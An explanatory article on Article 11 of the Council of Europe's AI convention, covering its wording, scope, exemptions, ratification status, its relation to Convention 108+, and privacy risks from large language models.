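# Privacy and personal data protection under Article 11 of the Council of Europe's AI convention

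## The convention, its privacy article and its legal status

Article 11 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states to protect privacy and personal data throughout the life of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The convention, whose full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", is number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series and opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its duties fall on governments, and on the European Union, which may join alongside states. Each government must then decide what its public bodies and companies have to do. As of late November 2026 the convention had not entered into force, so Article 11 did not yet bind anyone.

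### The Council of Europe and the negotiation

European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to uphold human rights across the continent, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. It has 46 member states, whose foreign ministers form its Committee of Ministers. The committee adopted the AI treaty at its annual meeting in Strasbourg, the broadcaster VOV World reported.

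The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. Its members include all 27 EU countries and also non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. An EU regulation, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies directly in every EU country from its start date, whereas a Council of Europe treaty binds only the states that choose to ratify it. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the EU governments meet, is easily confused with the Council of Europe but is an EU institution. It circulated a copy of the treaty text, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), two weeks before the signing.

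The Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, describes the history of the negotiation. According to its opening note, the report may help readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. In December 2021, an ad hoc committee finished a paper on what a legal framework for AI might contain. The Committee of Ministers then told the ad hoc committee's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, to draft a binding instrument built on "general common principles" and "conducive to innovation".

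Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the drafting as observers: Canada, the United States, five Latin American countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and its delegation included the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also attended as observers, as did bodies such as UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

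A framework convention sets out principles and general duties, and leaves the detail to each state's own law and to later agreements. The Council of Europe had already used this form for the protection of national minorities. The duties are binding once the treaty is in force, but states have a good deal of room in how they meet them. The preamble of the AI treaty allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and a Conference of the Parties, the future assembly of the states that have joined, may consider such additions. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the drafters wanted states to apply their existing human rights duties to a new technology, and did not intend any provision to create new human rights.

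Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The drafters took the wording from the OECD's definition of November 2023 so that the term would have the same meaning across international texts. The definition covers chatbots and models that learned from past loans how to score new applicants, but not programs that only carry out rules people wrote in advance.

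### The text of Article 11

The article is one sentence with two limbs. It requires each Party, meaning each state or organisation that has joined the treaty, to adopt or maintain measures with two results across the activities in an AI system's lifecycle:

- Under limb (a), "privacy rights of individuals and their personal data are protected", and the means include the domestic and international laws, standards and frameworks that apply to that Party.
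- Under limb (b), individuals have "effective guarantees and safeguards", consistent with the Party's existing legal obligations at home and abroad.

Article 11 relies on other law, such as the GDPR or Convention 108+ (the modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty), for rules on consent, retention periods, fines and the right to see one's own file. It contains none of these rules itself, although data protection statutes usually do.

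Article 11 belongs to Chapter III, which sets out the treaty's principles. The others concern dignity and autonomy (Article 7), transparency and oversight (Article 8), accountability (Article 9), equality (Article 10), reliability (Article 12) and safe innovation (Article 13). Article 6 requires each Party to implement these principles in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system. The drafters kept them general so that they could apply in rapidly changing circumstances. Article 11 is nonetheless worded more firmly than some of the other articles. It requires measures "to ensure" protection, while Article 12 provides for measures "to promote" reliability, and only "as appropriate".

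The principles also affect one another. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report gives as its first reason for Article 11 that many of the other principles depend on privacy and data protection. The commentary on dignity, for example, warns against reducing people to "mere data points", and it is hard to see how a state could prevent that while leaving their data unprotected. But privacy can also conflict with another principle. Releasing the records behind a medical model would help outsiders check how it works, but would also expose the patients. The Explanatory Report acknowledges that disclosure may conflict with privacy, and leaves each Party to balance the two without altering the human rights law that applies to it.

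The other reasons for the article are more practical. Many industries base their business models on collecting personal data, and government agencies, including the police, use automated systems that collect, process and generate such data for decisions that directly affect people's lives. Because AI systems run mainly on data, the drafters concluded that building and using them without safeguards could seriously endanger privacy.

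The negotiators also thought there was enough common ground for a shared rule. Their states differ in legal tradition, specific rules and enforcement, but the Explanatory Report points to a commitment to privacy in four existing texts: Article 17 of the United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 11 of the American Convention on Human Rights. These texts do not all cover the same states. A European government and a Latin American one could therefore agree that privacy deserves protection without agreeing on one code for it. This partly explains why Article 11 of the AI convention refers to "applicable" law and does not set out a code of its own.

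### Privacy, personal data and the lifecycle

The Framework Convention defines neither privacy nor personal data. In ordinary legal use, privacy is a person's interest in keeping parts of life free from other people's observation and interference. A city that uses face recognition on its street cameras to log who enters an addiction clinic intrudes on the visitors' privacy, even if nobody misuses the log.

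Personal data is information about a person who has been or could be identified, such as a hospital record that pairs a patient's name with a diagnosis. It includes public information, such as a name and job title on a company's website. It also includes information the person never provided. If a shop's AI system infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, that inference is personal data.

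Lifecycle activities are everything people do with an AI system from its design to its retirement, whoever does it. Borrowing from the OECD's work, the Council of Europe gives eight examples in the Explanatory Report. A benefits office that wants software to flag suspicious claims would pass through them roughly as follows:

1. Planning and design: the office decides which facts about claimants the system will use.
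2. Data collection and processing: it gathers and cleans the files of past claimants.
3. Development: a contractor builds a model from those files, or fine-tunes an existing one.
4. Testing, verification and validation: the contractor runs the model on real cases and checks the results.
5. Supply: the contractor makes the system available to the office.
6. Deployment: the office connects it to live claims.
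7. Operation and monitoring: the system scores new claimants while staff watch for errors.
8. Retirement: the office switches the system off and has to decide what happens to the files and scores.

Nearly every step here involves personal data. The people in the old files are exposed long before the system scores anyone, so a rule that covered only the finished system would not protect them.

The eight stages are only examples. The drafters left them out of the treaty text because the steps vary with the technology and change over time. They also do not have to happen in order. If the benefits office later wanted the same system to predict who will find work, much of the cycle could start again. The treaty does, however, exempt national defence and, under certain conditions, national security and research.

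### Signature, ratification and entry into force

By signing the convention, a government signals support for it but is not yet bound by it. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the convention, usually after approval at home, by depositing a formal document with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. "Acceptance" and "approval" are other names for a step with the same effect. The convention binds the states that have ratified it from the date it enters into force.

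Article 30 requires five ratifications for the treaty to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month following the end of a three-month period. If the fifth ratification had arrived on 10 December 2026, the three months would have ended on 10 March 2027 and the treaty would have entered into force on 1 April. The waiting period for a signatory that ratifies later is calculated in the same way.

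The treaty is open for signature to 58 possible signatories: the Council of Europe's 46 member states, the eleven other states that helped to draft it, and the EU. Other countries, such as Brazil or India, can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if they receive an invitation that every existing Party agrees to. A state cannot exclude Article 11 when it joins, because the only reservation the treaty permits is for federal states and concerns the division of powers between the central government and the regions.

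Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch government's status table, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, gives the date of every signature. Because the threshold depends on membership of the Council of Europe, the table below separates members from non-members.

| Signed | Member states of the Council of Europe | Others |
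|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union, Israel, United States |
| Later in 2024 | Montenegro (5 November) | |
| 2025 | Liechtenstein (27 February), Switzerland (27 March), Ukraine (15 May), Bosnia and Herzegovina (9 December) | Canada and Japan (11 February), Uruguay (2 September) |
| 2026 | Armenia (27 January), North Macedonia (8 May), Albania (15 June) | |

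Only two of the 21 had ratified by late November 2026. The EU was first, on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the October list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly record of signatures and ratifications. The November list had no further entry for the AI treaty.

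The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. The treaty therefore still needed three ratifications, at least two of them from member states. Fourteen member states had signed but not ratified. No EU country had signed in its own name.

Some web pages give a different account. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly announced that the treaty had enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France and Norway, to enter into force on 1 November 2025. In the Overheid.nl table, as it stood on 23 October 2026, the United Kingdom and Norway had signed but not ratified, and France did not appear. The first ratification came more than six months after the announced start date.

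The treaty has not entered into force, so its duties have not begun even for the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which have consented to them. Each Party must submit its first report on what it has done within two years of becoming a Party, and that period has not started for anyone. The Conference of the Parties, which could make recommendations on how to interpret Article 11, does not exist yet. The privacy and data protection laws that the article refers to do not depend on the treaty, and those already in force continue to apply.

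## What Article 11 requires, of whom, and with what exceptions

Article 11 requires governments to achieve a result but largely lets them choose the method. How much they must do depends on a few phrases in its single sentence, on who runs the AI system, and on exceptions for national security, defence and research.

### The wording

"Adopt or maintain" means that a Party need not pass a new law if its existing laws meet the requirement. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report accepts new and existing measures equally, and gives data protection legislation as an example of existing law a Party could rely on. A Party may also use official guidance, internal circulars, court decisions or agreements with industry.

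A Party still has to check that these measures work. Under Article 1, measures must reflect how severe and probable the harm is, and the drafters expected each Party to begin by assessing the risks. An old data protection act might let people see the records an agency holds about them, but not the scores that a model infers from those records. A government that kept such an act without examining the gap would have maintained a measure but might not have ensured protection.

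"Ensure" in Article 11 is stronger than "seek to ensure", which Article 15 uses for telling people they are dealing with an AI system, but it cannot require states to prevent every privacy breach. The Explanatory Report describes human rights duties as obligations of result, which leave states free to choose the means as long as the outcome conforms to the law. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*), finds this description confusing. Harm alone does not put a state in breach of human rights law. A breach depends on whether the authorities knew or should have known of the risk, whether they could have reduced it, and whether it was reasonable to expect them to. On this approach, a single leak from a hospital's AI system would not in itself breach Article 11, but leaving hospitals free to paste patient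 records into any chatbot probably would.

"Applicable" laws are those that already apply to the Party. Joining the AI treaty would not require Japan to follow the GDPR at home, and Article 11 would not bind a state outside Convention 108+ to that convention's duties. But limb (a) requires protection "including through" applicable laws, so those laws are one means of protection and may not be enough. Limb (b) ties its safeguards more closely to a Party's existing obligations.

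The Explanatory Report does not define "standards and frameworks". The term seems broad enough to include non-legal texts, such as a technical standard for removing names from training data.

"Effective guarantees and safeguards" are the protections people usually have under data protection law, such as the ability to see their own file and have mistakes corrected. These safeguards would hardly be effective if an agency took three years to answer a request. Stoyanova classes limb (a) as a substantive duty and limb (b) as a procedural one. The published drafts suggest that neither limb was controversial in the negotiations.

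Since the treaty does not define privacy, the nearest thing to a definition is a list in paragraph 81 of the Explanatory Report. It names five partly overlapping interests, which national laws recognise to different degrees:

- limiting other people's access to one's experiences and dealings
- keeping certain personal matters secret
- having some control over information about oneself
- personhood, which includes identity, dignity and autonomy
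- intimacy, and physical, psychological or moral integrity

Data protection law deals mainly with control over information, but the list also includes psychological integrity. A camera that detects students' emotions during an exam could intrude on that integrity even if it deleted every image immediately.

### Whether the article adds anything

The Explanatory Report supports two readings of Article 11. On the narrow one, the article changes very little. In paragraph 13, the drafters disclaim creating any new human rights or human rights obligations, and paragraph 81 adds that the article is "not intended to endorse or require any particular regulatory measures". On this reading, a Party that already has privacy laws could cite them and make no changes.

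On the broad reading, the article imposes a duty to act. In paragraph 82, the drafters say they consider it "to require Parties to take measures to protect privacy". Paragraph 126 limits the treaty's references to domestic law to cases where that law protects people better than international law does. A government therefore could not defend poor protection by pointing out that its own statutes require no more.

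The choice between these readings hardly matters for a country with a full data protection law and a regulator to enforce it. Most of the states that negotiated the treaty have such a law, according to the Council of Europe. The choice matters more for a Party with little legal protection for personal data. Suppose a state has a short privacy clause in its constitution and has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, but has no data protection act and no regulator. Its police buy software that uses phone records to predict who will commit burglary.

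On the narrow reading, this state could keep its constitutional clause and do nothing else. That is difficult to reconcile with the words "shall" and "ensure", because a clause that nobody can use against the police does not ensure anything. On the broad reading, the Covenant sets a minimum, and the state has to make that minimum effective for people whose phone records the software analyses. It could do so by passing a data protection act, issuing binding rules for the police or giving an ombudsman power over the software. Article 11 would not oblige it to copy the GDPR or set any particular retention period. Limb (b) would add little here, because it refers to existing legal obligations and this state has few.

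The broad reading is therefore more convincing on whether a Party must act, while the narrow reading is more convincing on what the Party must put into law. This is compatible with paragraph 13, which excludes new human rights but, in the same sentence, describes the treaty's provisions as legally binding obligations that help Parties apply existing rights to AI. A court could still disagree because the Explanatory Report does not bind it, although Stoyanova argues that the report and the published drafts are legitimate aids to interpreting the treaty.

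Several critics doubted that such general duties would achieve much. On 11 March 2024, as the final negotiating session opened, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024) warned that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity". It expected states to apply the treaty differently because its provisions were general and "largely declarative", and it regretted that the draft prohibited no uses of AI outright. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) was more positive about the finished text. Its *Text of first legally binding global instrument to address risks* called the treaty "an effective legal framework at the global level".

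In April 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of the national parliaments of Council of Europe states, gave its opinion on the draft treaty. Its rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), regretted in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* that the treaty presents privacy as a principle rather than an individual right. The negotiating states had already accepted privacy as a right in other treaties, so calling it one here would not have created a new right. The Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities, by contrast, does refer to individual rights. After the AI treaty's adoption, ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024), a statement on behalf of international civil society groups, likewise criticised vague commitments "that turn rights into general principles".

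The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the negotiations, also objected that frequent references to domestic law conflict with the aim of setting common international standards. Ævarsdóttir shared the concern, but noted that paragraph 126 makes international obligations the minimum if Parties apply it consistently.

The general wording can also be defended. A 2020 feasibility study for the Council of Europe, which Stoyanova describes, gave three reasons to prefer a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to join. Stoyanova adds that general duties are not necessarily weak, because courts can use the treaty's principles to develop the human rights law they already apply. Article 11 will have this benefit only if judges use it in this way.

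### Public authorities, contractors and other companies

Article 3 of the treaty divides AI systems by who is responsible for them. Each Party must apply the whole convention, including Article 11, to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The term "public authority" covers ministries, town councils and independent public agencies, as well as private persons when they exercise official powers. The rule also covers companies that work under a government contract or provide a public service for the state, so a government cannot avoid Article 11 by outsourcing. The boundary is less clear for companies whose work merely resembles a public service, and Stoyanova expects disputes over what counts as acting on the state's behalf.

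For all other private actors, each Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must either apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must state its choice in a private-actor declaration when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time. A Party must address the risks in both cases, but the Explanatory Report allows it to do so with administrative or voluntary measures instead of legislation.

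Norway and Ukraine made different choices in their declarations, which the Overheid.nl treaty table reproduces. Norway undertook to apply Chapters II to VI, which contain Article 11 and the rules on remedies and risk management, to private actors. Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

Suppose a private employer in Norway and another in Ukraine use AI to rank job applicants. If both states ratify and the treaty enters into force, Norway will have to extend Article 11's protection to the applicants there. Ukraine will have to address the risks to its applicants, but could try to do so through a voluntary code for employers. It could not use its declaration to reduce its privacy duties under other treaties. In practice, the two options may differ less than they appear to. Stoyanova finds them hard to distinguish clearly because the treaty leaves Parties wide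 discretion under either.

Shortly before Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified, the same table listed one other private-actor declaration, from the EU, and none from Bosnia and Herzegovina. The country may have made one when it ratified, because a Party that has not made its declaration at signature must do so at ratification.

The split between public and private actors came late in the negotiations. Drafts published before July 2023 covered AI activities by public and private actors alike. Some negotiating states would not accept this, according to Ævarsdóttir, and the final compromise reached the full committee too late for meaningful discussion. Ævarsdóttir called the result "à la carte". The Assembly saw "a significant loophole", because private companies develop and run many AI systems. It urged all member states to choose full application, and hoped that the duty to report on private actors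 would put pressure on those that chose otherwise.

### National security, defence and research

A Party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security, whether an intelligence service or a private company carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The exception covers only a system's security uses. If a border agency used one face recognition system to find spies and check ordinary travellers' tickets, the convention would still apply to the ticket checks. It also applies to regular police work, unless national security is at stake.

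The treaty does not cover national defence at all. This exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's statute, which leaves defence outside the organisation's work. Other international law still applies to military AI.

Ævarsdóttir considered the security exemption unjustified. Human rights treaties already let states restrict rights for security reasons, as long as the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Assembly proposed replacing the exemption with a test like this and deleting the separate defence clause, but the adopted text kept both the exemption and the clause. This considerably limits Article 11, because intelligence services are among the most intrusive users of personal data, and people under their surveillance must rely on other privacy law.

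Research and development is exempt while a system is not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trains a model on invented patient records would normally be exempt, but probably not if it tests a diagnostic model on real patients. The exemption is less clear for a laboratory that trains a model on real records but tests it on nobody, because the training could interfere with the patients' privacy but the text mentions only "testing or similar activities".

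This gap narrows when a developer releases the system. According to paragraph 34 of the Explanatory Report, systems made available as a result of exempt research would "in principle" have to comply with the convention, including in their design and development. A developer who gathered personal data during the exempt phase could therefore face questions about it later. If the developer never releases the system, the patients would have to rely on domestic law and existing human rights law, which the exemption does not suspend.

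### Remedies and oversight in a welfare case

An example can illustrate the treaty's rules on risk, remedies and oversight. Suppose a welfare agency hires a contractor whose model gives every claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100. Staff investigate anyone who scores above 80 and can suspend payments. A cleaner whose earnings vary from week to week scores 91 and loses the benefit.

The agency is a public authority and the contractor works on its behalf, so the whole convention applies to both, whatever the state has declared about other companies. The national security exemption does not cover checking benefit claims. If the contractor first built the model as an internal experiment, the research exemption may have covered that work, but once the agency uses the model, its design and development must also comply.

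Article 16 requires the state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, starting before the model scores any claims and continuing throughout the system's life. These measures must include documentation and monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use and considering the views of people whose rights may be affected. In this case, a test on past claims could show whether the model mistakes irregular earnings for fraud. Each Party must also assess whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, but each decides which uses are incompatible with human rights.

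Article 11 requires the state to ensure that the law protects claimants' files when the contractor trains the model and when the agency runs it. Whether the agency may add bank or health records depends on the domestic and international law that binds the state, because Article 11 does not list permitted data. The cleaner should also have effective safeguards, which might include the ability to see and correct the earnings figures that the model used.

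After the suspension, the cleaner needs to know enough to challenge it. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, to the extent that the state's international obligations call for them. It adds three supporting measures:

- The state must ensure that someone documents relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and gives it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected.
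- The information must be sufficient for those people to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed".
- They must have an effective possibility of complaining to the competent authorities.

Each Party decides what "significantly" and "substantially" mean, consistently with its human rights obligations. There is a strong case that losing the income that pays the rent is a significant effect. If staff never look at anyone scoring below 80, the score largely determines who is at risk of suspension, even if the agency argues that an investigator made the decision and the score only opened the file. The agency might also withhold details, arguing that fraudsters could exploit them, since the Explanatory Report allows exceptions for important public interests. Stoyanova criticises the threshold of significance because human rights law ordinarily requires a remedy for minor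 interferences too.

Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees where a system significantly affects human rights. The Explanatory Report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example, and says the reviewer should, where appropriate, have the necessary competence and authority. The Assembly wanted the article itself to mention human review, but the final text does not. Article 15 also has a rule on notifying people who interact with an AI system, but it would probably not help the cleaner, who dealt only with forms and staff while the model ran in the background.

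An independent body should be able to look into the scheme as a whole. Article 26 requires each Party to have one or more oversight mechanisms with the powers, expertise and resources they need, and an existing data protection authority could fill this role. The same body might also handle the cleaner's complaint, although the treaty does not require this. Stoyanova found that the first draft provided for national supervisory authorities, whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system. The negotiators removed the possibility of a ban and later replaced the authorities with more loosely defined "mechanisms".

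The state would report periodically on its measures to the Conference of the Parties under Article 24. The Conference's recommendations would not bind the state, although Parties should consider them in good faith. If another Party thought the state was breaking the treaty, the two would have to negotiate or agree on another peaceful means of settlement. The convention creates no court, and the cleaner could not use it to bring a complaint to any international body.

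The cleaner could still go to a national court and, in a Council of Europe member state, eventually to the European Court of Human Rights. The claim there would rest on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets that convention, so Article 11 might influence the outcome indirectly. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the court had not ruled on harm from an AI system, although it had decided a case on face recognition in Russia. National courts had gone further. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several agencies and flag possible welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, which it interpreted using the GDPR's data protection principles.

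## How Article 11 relates to Convention 108+

The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, dates from 1981 and protects people when organisations process their personal data automatically. A 2018 protocol modernised it as Convention 108+, which contains many of the detailed rules that Article 11 leaves to other law. However, a state can join the AI treaty without joining either version of Convention 108.

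### The textual link

Article 11 refers to "domestic and international laws, standards and frameworks" but names none of them. The preamble names Convention 108 and its protocols, but only as an example of where privacy rights and data protection come from. A preamble also guides interpretation without imposing duties. Paragraph 83 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report describes Convention 108+ as "one such instrument", alongside the GDPR and the national laws of the negotiating states. It adds only that Convention 108+ covers the public and private sectors and that states anywhere in the world can join it.

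Canada could therefore ratify the AI treaty and still have no obligations under Convention 108+. But a state that belongs to both treaties cannot use Article 11's general wording to avoid its stricter duties under Convention 108+, because Article 21 of the AI treaty preserves a Party's rights and obligations under other international agreements.

### How the wording changed

Convention 108 was only an example from the start. The Council of Europe's revised zero draft, which the negotiators used for their first reading, had a preamble that mentioned the right to privacy and data protection, and gave Convention 108 as one source of both. After that reading, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) set out three options in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed:

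- Option A stayed close to the zero draft but left open whether to write "right to" privacy or "protections for" privacy.
- Option B referred to the right to respect for private and family life, and to a right to data protection "for Parties to" Convention 108.
- Option C referred to the same two rights, but "as applicable and conferred, for example, by" Convention 108.

The draft of 18 December 2023 still contained all three options. In March 2024 the Committee of Ministers sent the Parliamentary Assembly a text without brackets, which is the text Ævarsdóttir reported on. Its preamble combined A and C, and the adopted treaty kept the resulting phrase, "the privacy rights of individuals and the protection of personal data", with C's "as applicable" before the example. The words "as applicable" make clear that Convention 108 confers no rights on people in states that never joined it. The combined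 text dropped the explicit right to data protection that had appeared in B and C. Neither the drafts nor the Explanatory Report gives a reason for these changes.

The privacy article, then numbered Article 10, changed more. The July version was a proposal by the committee's chair and secretariat that the negotiators had not yet discussed. By December the whole article was in brackets and contained two phrases, later dropped, that would have weakened the duty. One required only measures "that seek to" ensure protection, and the other required safeguards only "if required under" existing law. The December draft had rival versions of the treaty's scope but not of this article, so the disagreement was probably about the article's wording and not about whether to protect privacy at all.

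Other changes strengthened the article. In July, limb (a) protected only "the privacy of individuals" and treated data protection law as a means to that end. By March it also protected personal data, which matters for information that is hardly private, such as a job title on a company's website. In limb (b), "appropriate" safeguards for "data subjects" became "effective" safeguards for "individuals". According to the Explanatory Report, both terms refer to the same people, but "individuals" could also cover someone whose data the system never processed, such as a resident of a street that police software marks as dangerous based on crime statistics.

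Two changes also weakened the text. "Each Party shall ensure" became a duty to adopt or maintain measures to ensure, and the reference to "personal data protection and data governance laws" was shortened to "laws". The second change probably matters little. The Explanatory Report still describes these laws as belonging to "the sphere of personal data protection", and explains that the drafters mentioned them because data protection plays a key role in safeguarding privacy and other rights.

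### What Convention 108+ supplies

The Council of Europe's *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), the consolidated text, contains much detail that Article 11 omits. The table compares the consolidated text with the older rules and matches each subject to the part of Article 11 it fits best. These matches are approximate because neither treaty makes them.

| Subject | Convention 108 and its 2001 protocol | Convention 108+ | Limb |
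|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful processing | Fair and lawful, for specified purposes, with no excessive data | Also proportionate at every stage, and with consent or another basis in law | (a) |
| Sensitive data | Extra safeguards for data on racial origin, political opinions, beliefs, health, sexual life and convictions | Adds genetic data, identifying biometric data, ethnic origin and trade-union membership | (a) |
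| Impact assessment | No such duty | Organisations must examine the likely impact on people's rights before they start | (a) |
| Transfers abroad | The protocol requires adequate protection in countries outside the convention, with exceptions | Similar rule, with approved contract clauses as one means of protection | (a) |
| Automated decisions | No specific right | A right to have one's views considered before a significant, solely automated decision | (b) |
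| Reasoning | No specific right | A right to learn the reasoning behind processing when its results apply to oneself | (b) |
| Supervision | The protocol requires independent authorities that can investigate | The authorities can also decide on violations and impose penalties | (b) |

Under Convention 108, the cleaner whose benefit the welfare agency suspended could obtain the earnings figures in her file and have mistakes corrected. Under Convention 108+, she could also ask for the reasoning that produced a score of 91, even if an investigator took the final decision. Her right to have her views considered is less certain because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and the agency would argue that the investigator's involvement means the suspension doesn't qualify. A statute can also authorise fully automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

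Convention 108+ would also help before the model scored anyone. The agency would have to examine the likely effects on claimants and design the processing to prevent or minimise interference with their rights. Article 16 of the AI treaty has a similar aim. It requires the state to have measures for managing risk, whereas Convention 108+ requires the state to place a specific duty on whoever controls the data.

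Convention 108+ reaches further than the AI treaty because it applies to both public bodies and private companies and has no equivalent of the treaty's declaration on private actors. Convention 108 also covers both, so job applicants in Ukraine already have its protection when a private employer processes their data, whatever "other appropriate measures" the Ukrainian government chooses under the AI treaty.

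Convention 108+ also covers national security and defence. A state may restrict many of its rules for those purposes, but only by law and only as far as is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Data processing for those purposes must still be subject to independent and effective review. The Parliamentary Assembly wanted a similar test in the AI treaty, but the treaty does not include it.

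### Status and membership

Convention 108+ is not in force either, because it needs 38 ratifications. Moldova became the 34th state to ratify it on 15 May 2026, at the same session in Chișinău at which the EU ratified the AI treaty, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). In June the committee that oversees Convention 108 counted 46 signatures in its *Abridged Report* (Council of Europe, 2026), so twelve signatories had yet to ratify.

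In late November 2026, Convention 108+ was apparently still four ratifications short of the 38 it needs. Moldova's is the latest in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, and the Council of Europe's treaty lists for September, October and November show no later one. Ratifications have slowed, with the same database listing nine between April and November 2023, none in 2024, two in 2025 and only Moldova's in 2026. After the 38th ratification, the new rules will bind only the states that have ratified them. Until then, a state can declare that it will apply them provisionally.

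The original treaty, Convention 108, still binds its Parties. It entered into force on 1 October 1985, according to the Council of Europe's *Treaties* page. The additional protocol on supervisory authorities and data transfers, which opened for signature in November 2001, binds only the states that joined it separately.

All 15 Council of Europe members that have signed the AI treaty are Parties to Convention 108, so it is "applicable" law for them under Article 11. Five of the 15 (Bosnia and Herzegovina, Liechtenstein, Moldova, San Marino and Switzerland) ratified Convention 108+ between May 2023 and May 2026, and some others ratified it earlier. The United Kingdom has signed but not ratified Convention 108+.

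Bosnia and Herzegovina is the only state to have ratified both the AI treaty and Convention 108+. If the AI treaty entered into force before Convention 108+, the country's "applicable" obligations would come from the original Convention 108, unless it had chosen to apply Convention 108+ provisionally. It could still use Convention 108+ as one of the "standards and frameworks" in Article 11(a).

The six signatories from outside the Council of Europe's membership are in different positions:

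- Uruguay is a Party to Convention 108 and has ratified Convention 108+. Its data protection authority has also approved the Council of Europe's model contract clauses for sending data abroad.
- The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have joined neither version.
- The EU is not a Party to Convention 108, although all its member states are. An amendment of 1999 would let it join, but every existing Party has to accept the amendment first. Convention 108+ is open to the EU directly.

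For the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, "applicable" law means their own statutes and the treaties they have accepted. All four are Parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but its privacy article has no rules on data files, so the detail has to come from domestic law. Japan has a general data protection act, Canada has separate federal acts for government and business, and Israel has a privacy protection law. The United States relies mainly on separate laws for areas such as health, credit and federal records. When it ratified the Covenant, it declared that people cannot rely on the articles directly in American courts.

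These differences would affect the protection people get under limb (b). Under US federal law, a lender that refuses someone credit generally has to give the main reasons. People scored by other kinds of software may have no comparable right, and Article 11 would not give them the one in Convention 108+.

### Guidance on large language models

The Convention 108 committee, made up of representatives of the Parties, also issues guidance, including guidelines on AI (2019) and facial recognition (2021). Since 2025 its main AI project has been on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

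In June 2025 the committee endorsed an expert report by Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025), *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, and decided to write guidelines on the subject. At the same meeting it adopted guidelines on Article 11 of Convention 108+, which covers exceptions and restrictions (Council of Europe, *Committee of Convention 108*, 2025). Those guidelines do not concern Article 11 of the AI treaty.

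The expert report explains why ordinary data protection rules are hard to apply to these models. PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) summarises one of its cases. In August 2024, Microsoft's chatbot falsely linked a German journalist to crimes from the trials he had covered for years, because his name had often appeared beside them in the training text. Convention 108 already requires accurate data and gives people a right to correction, but there was no single record to correct because the error came from associations inside the model.

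Models can also reproduce parts of their training data. Barberá and Popa-Fabre cite research in which a passage that appeared ten times in the data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates reduces this effect but can create other security weaknesses. Output filters do not reliably prevent leaks either, because people can write prompts that get around them.

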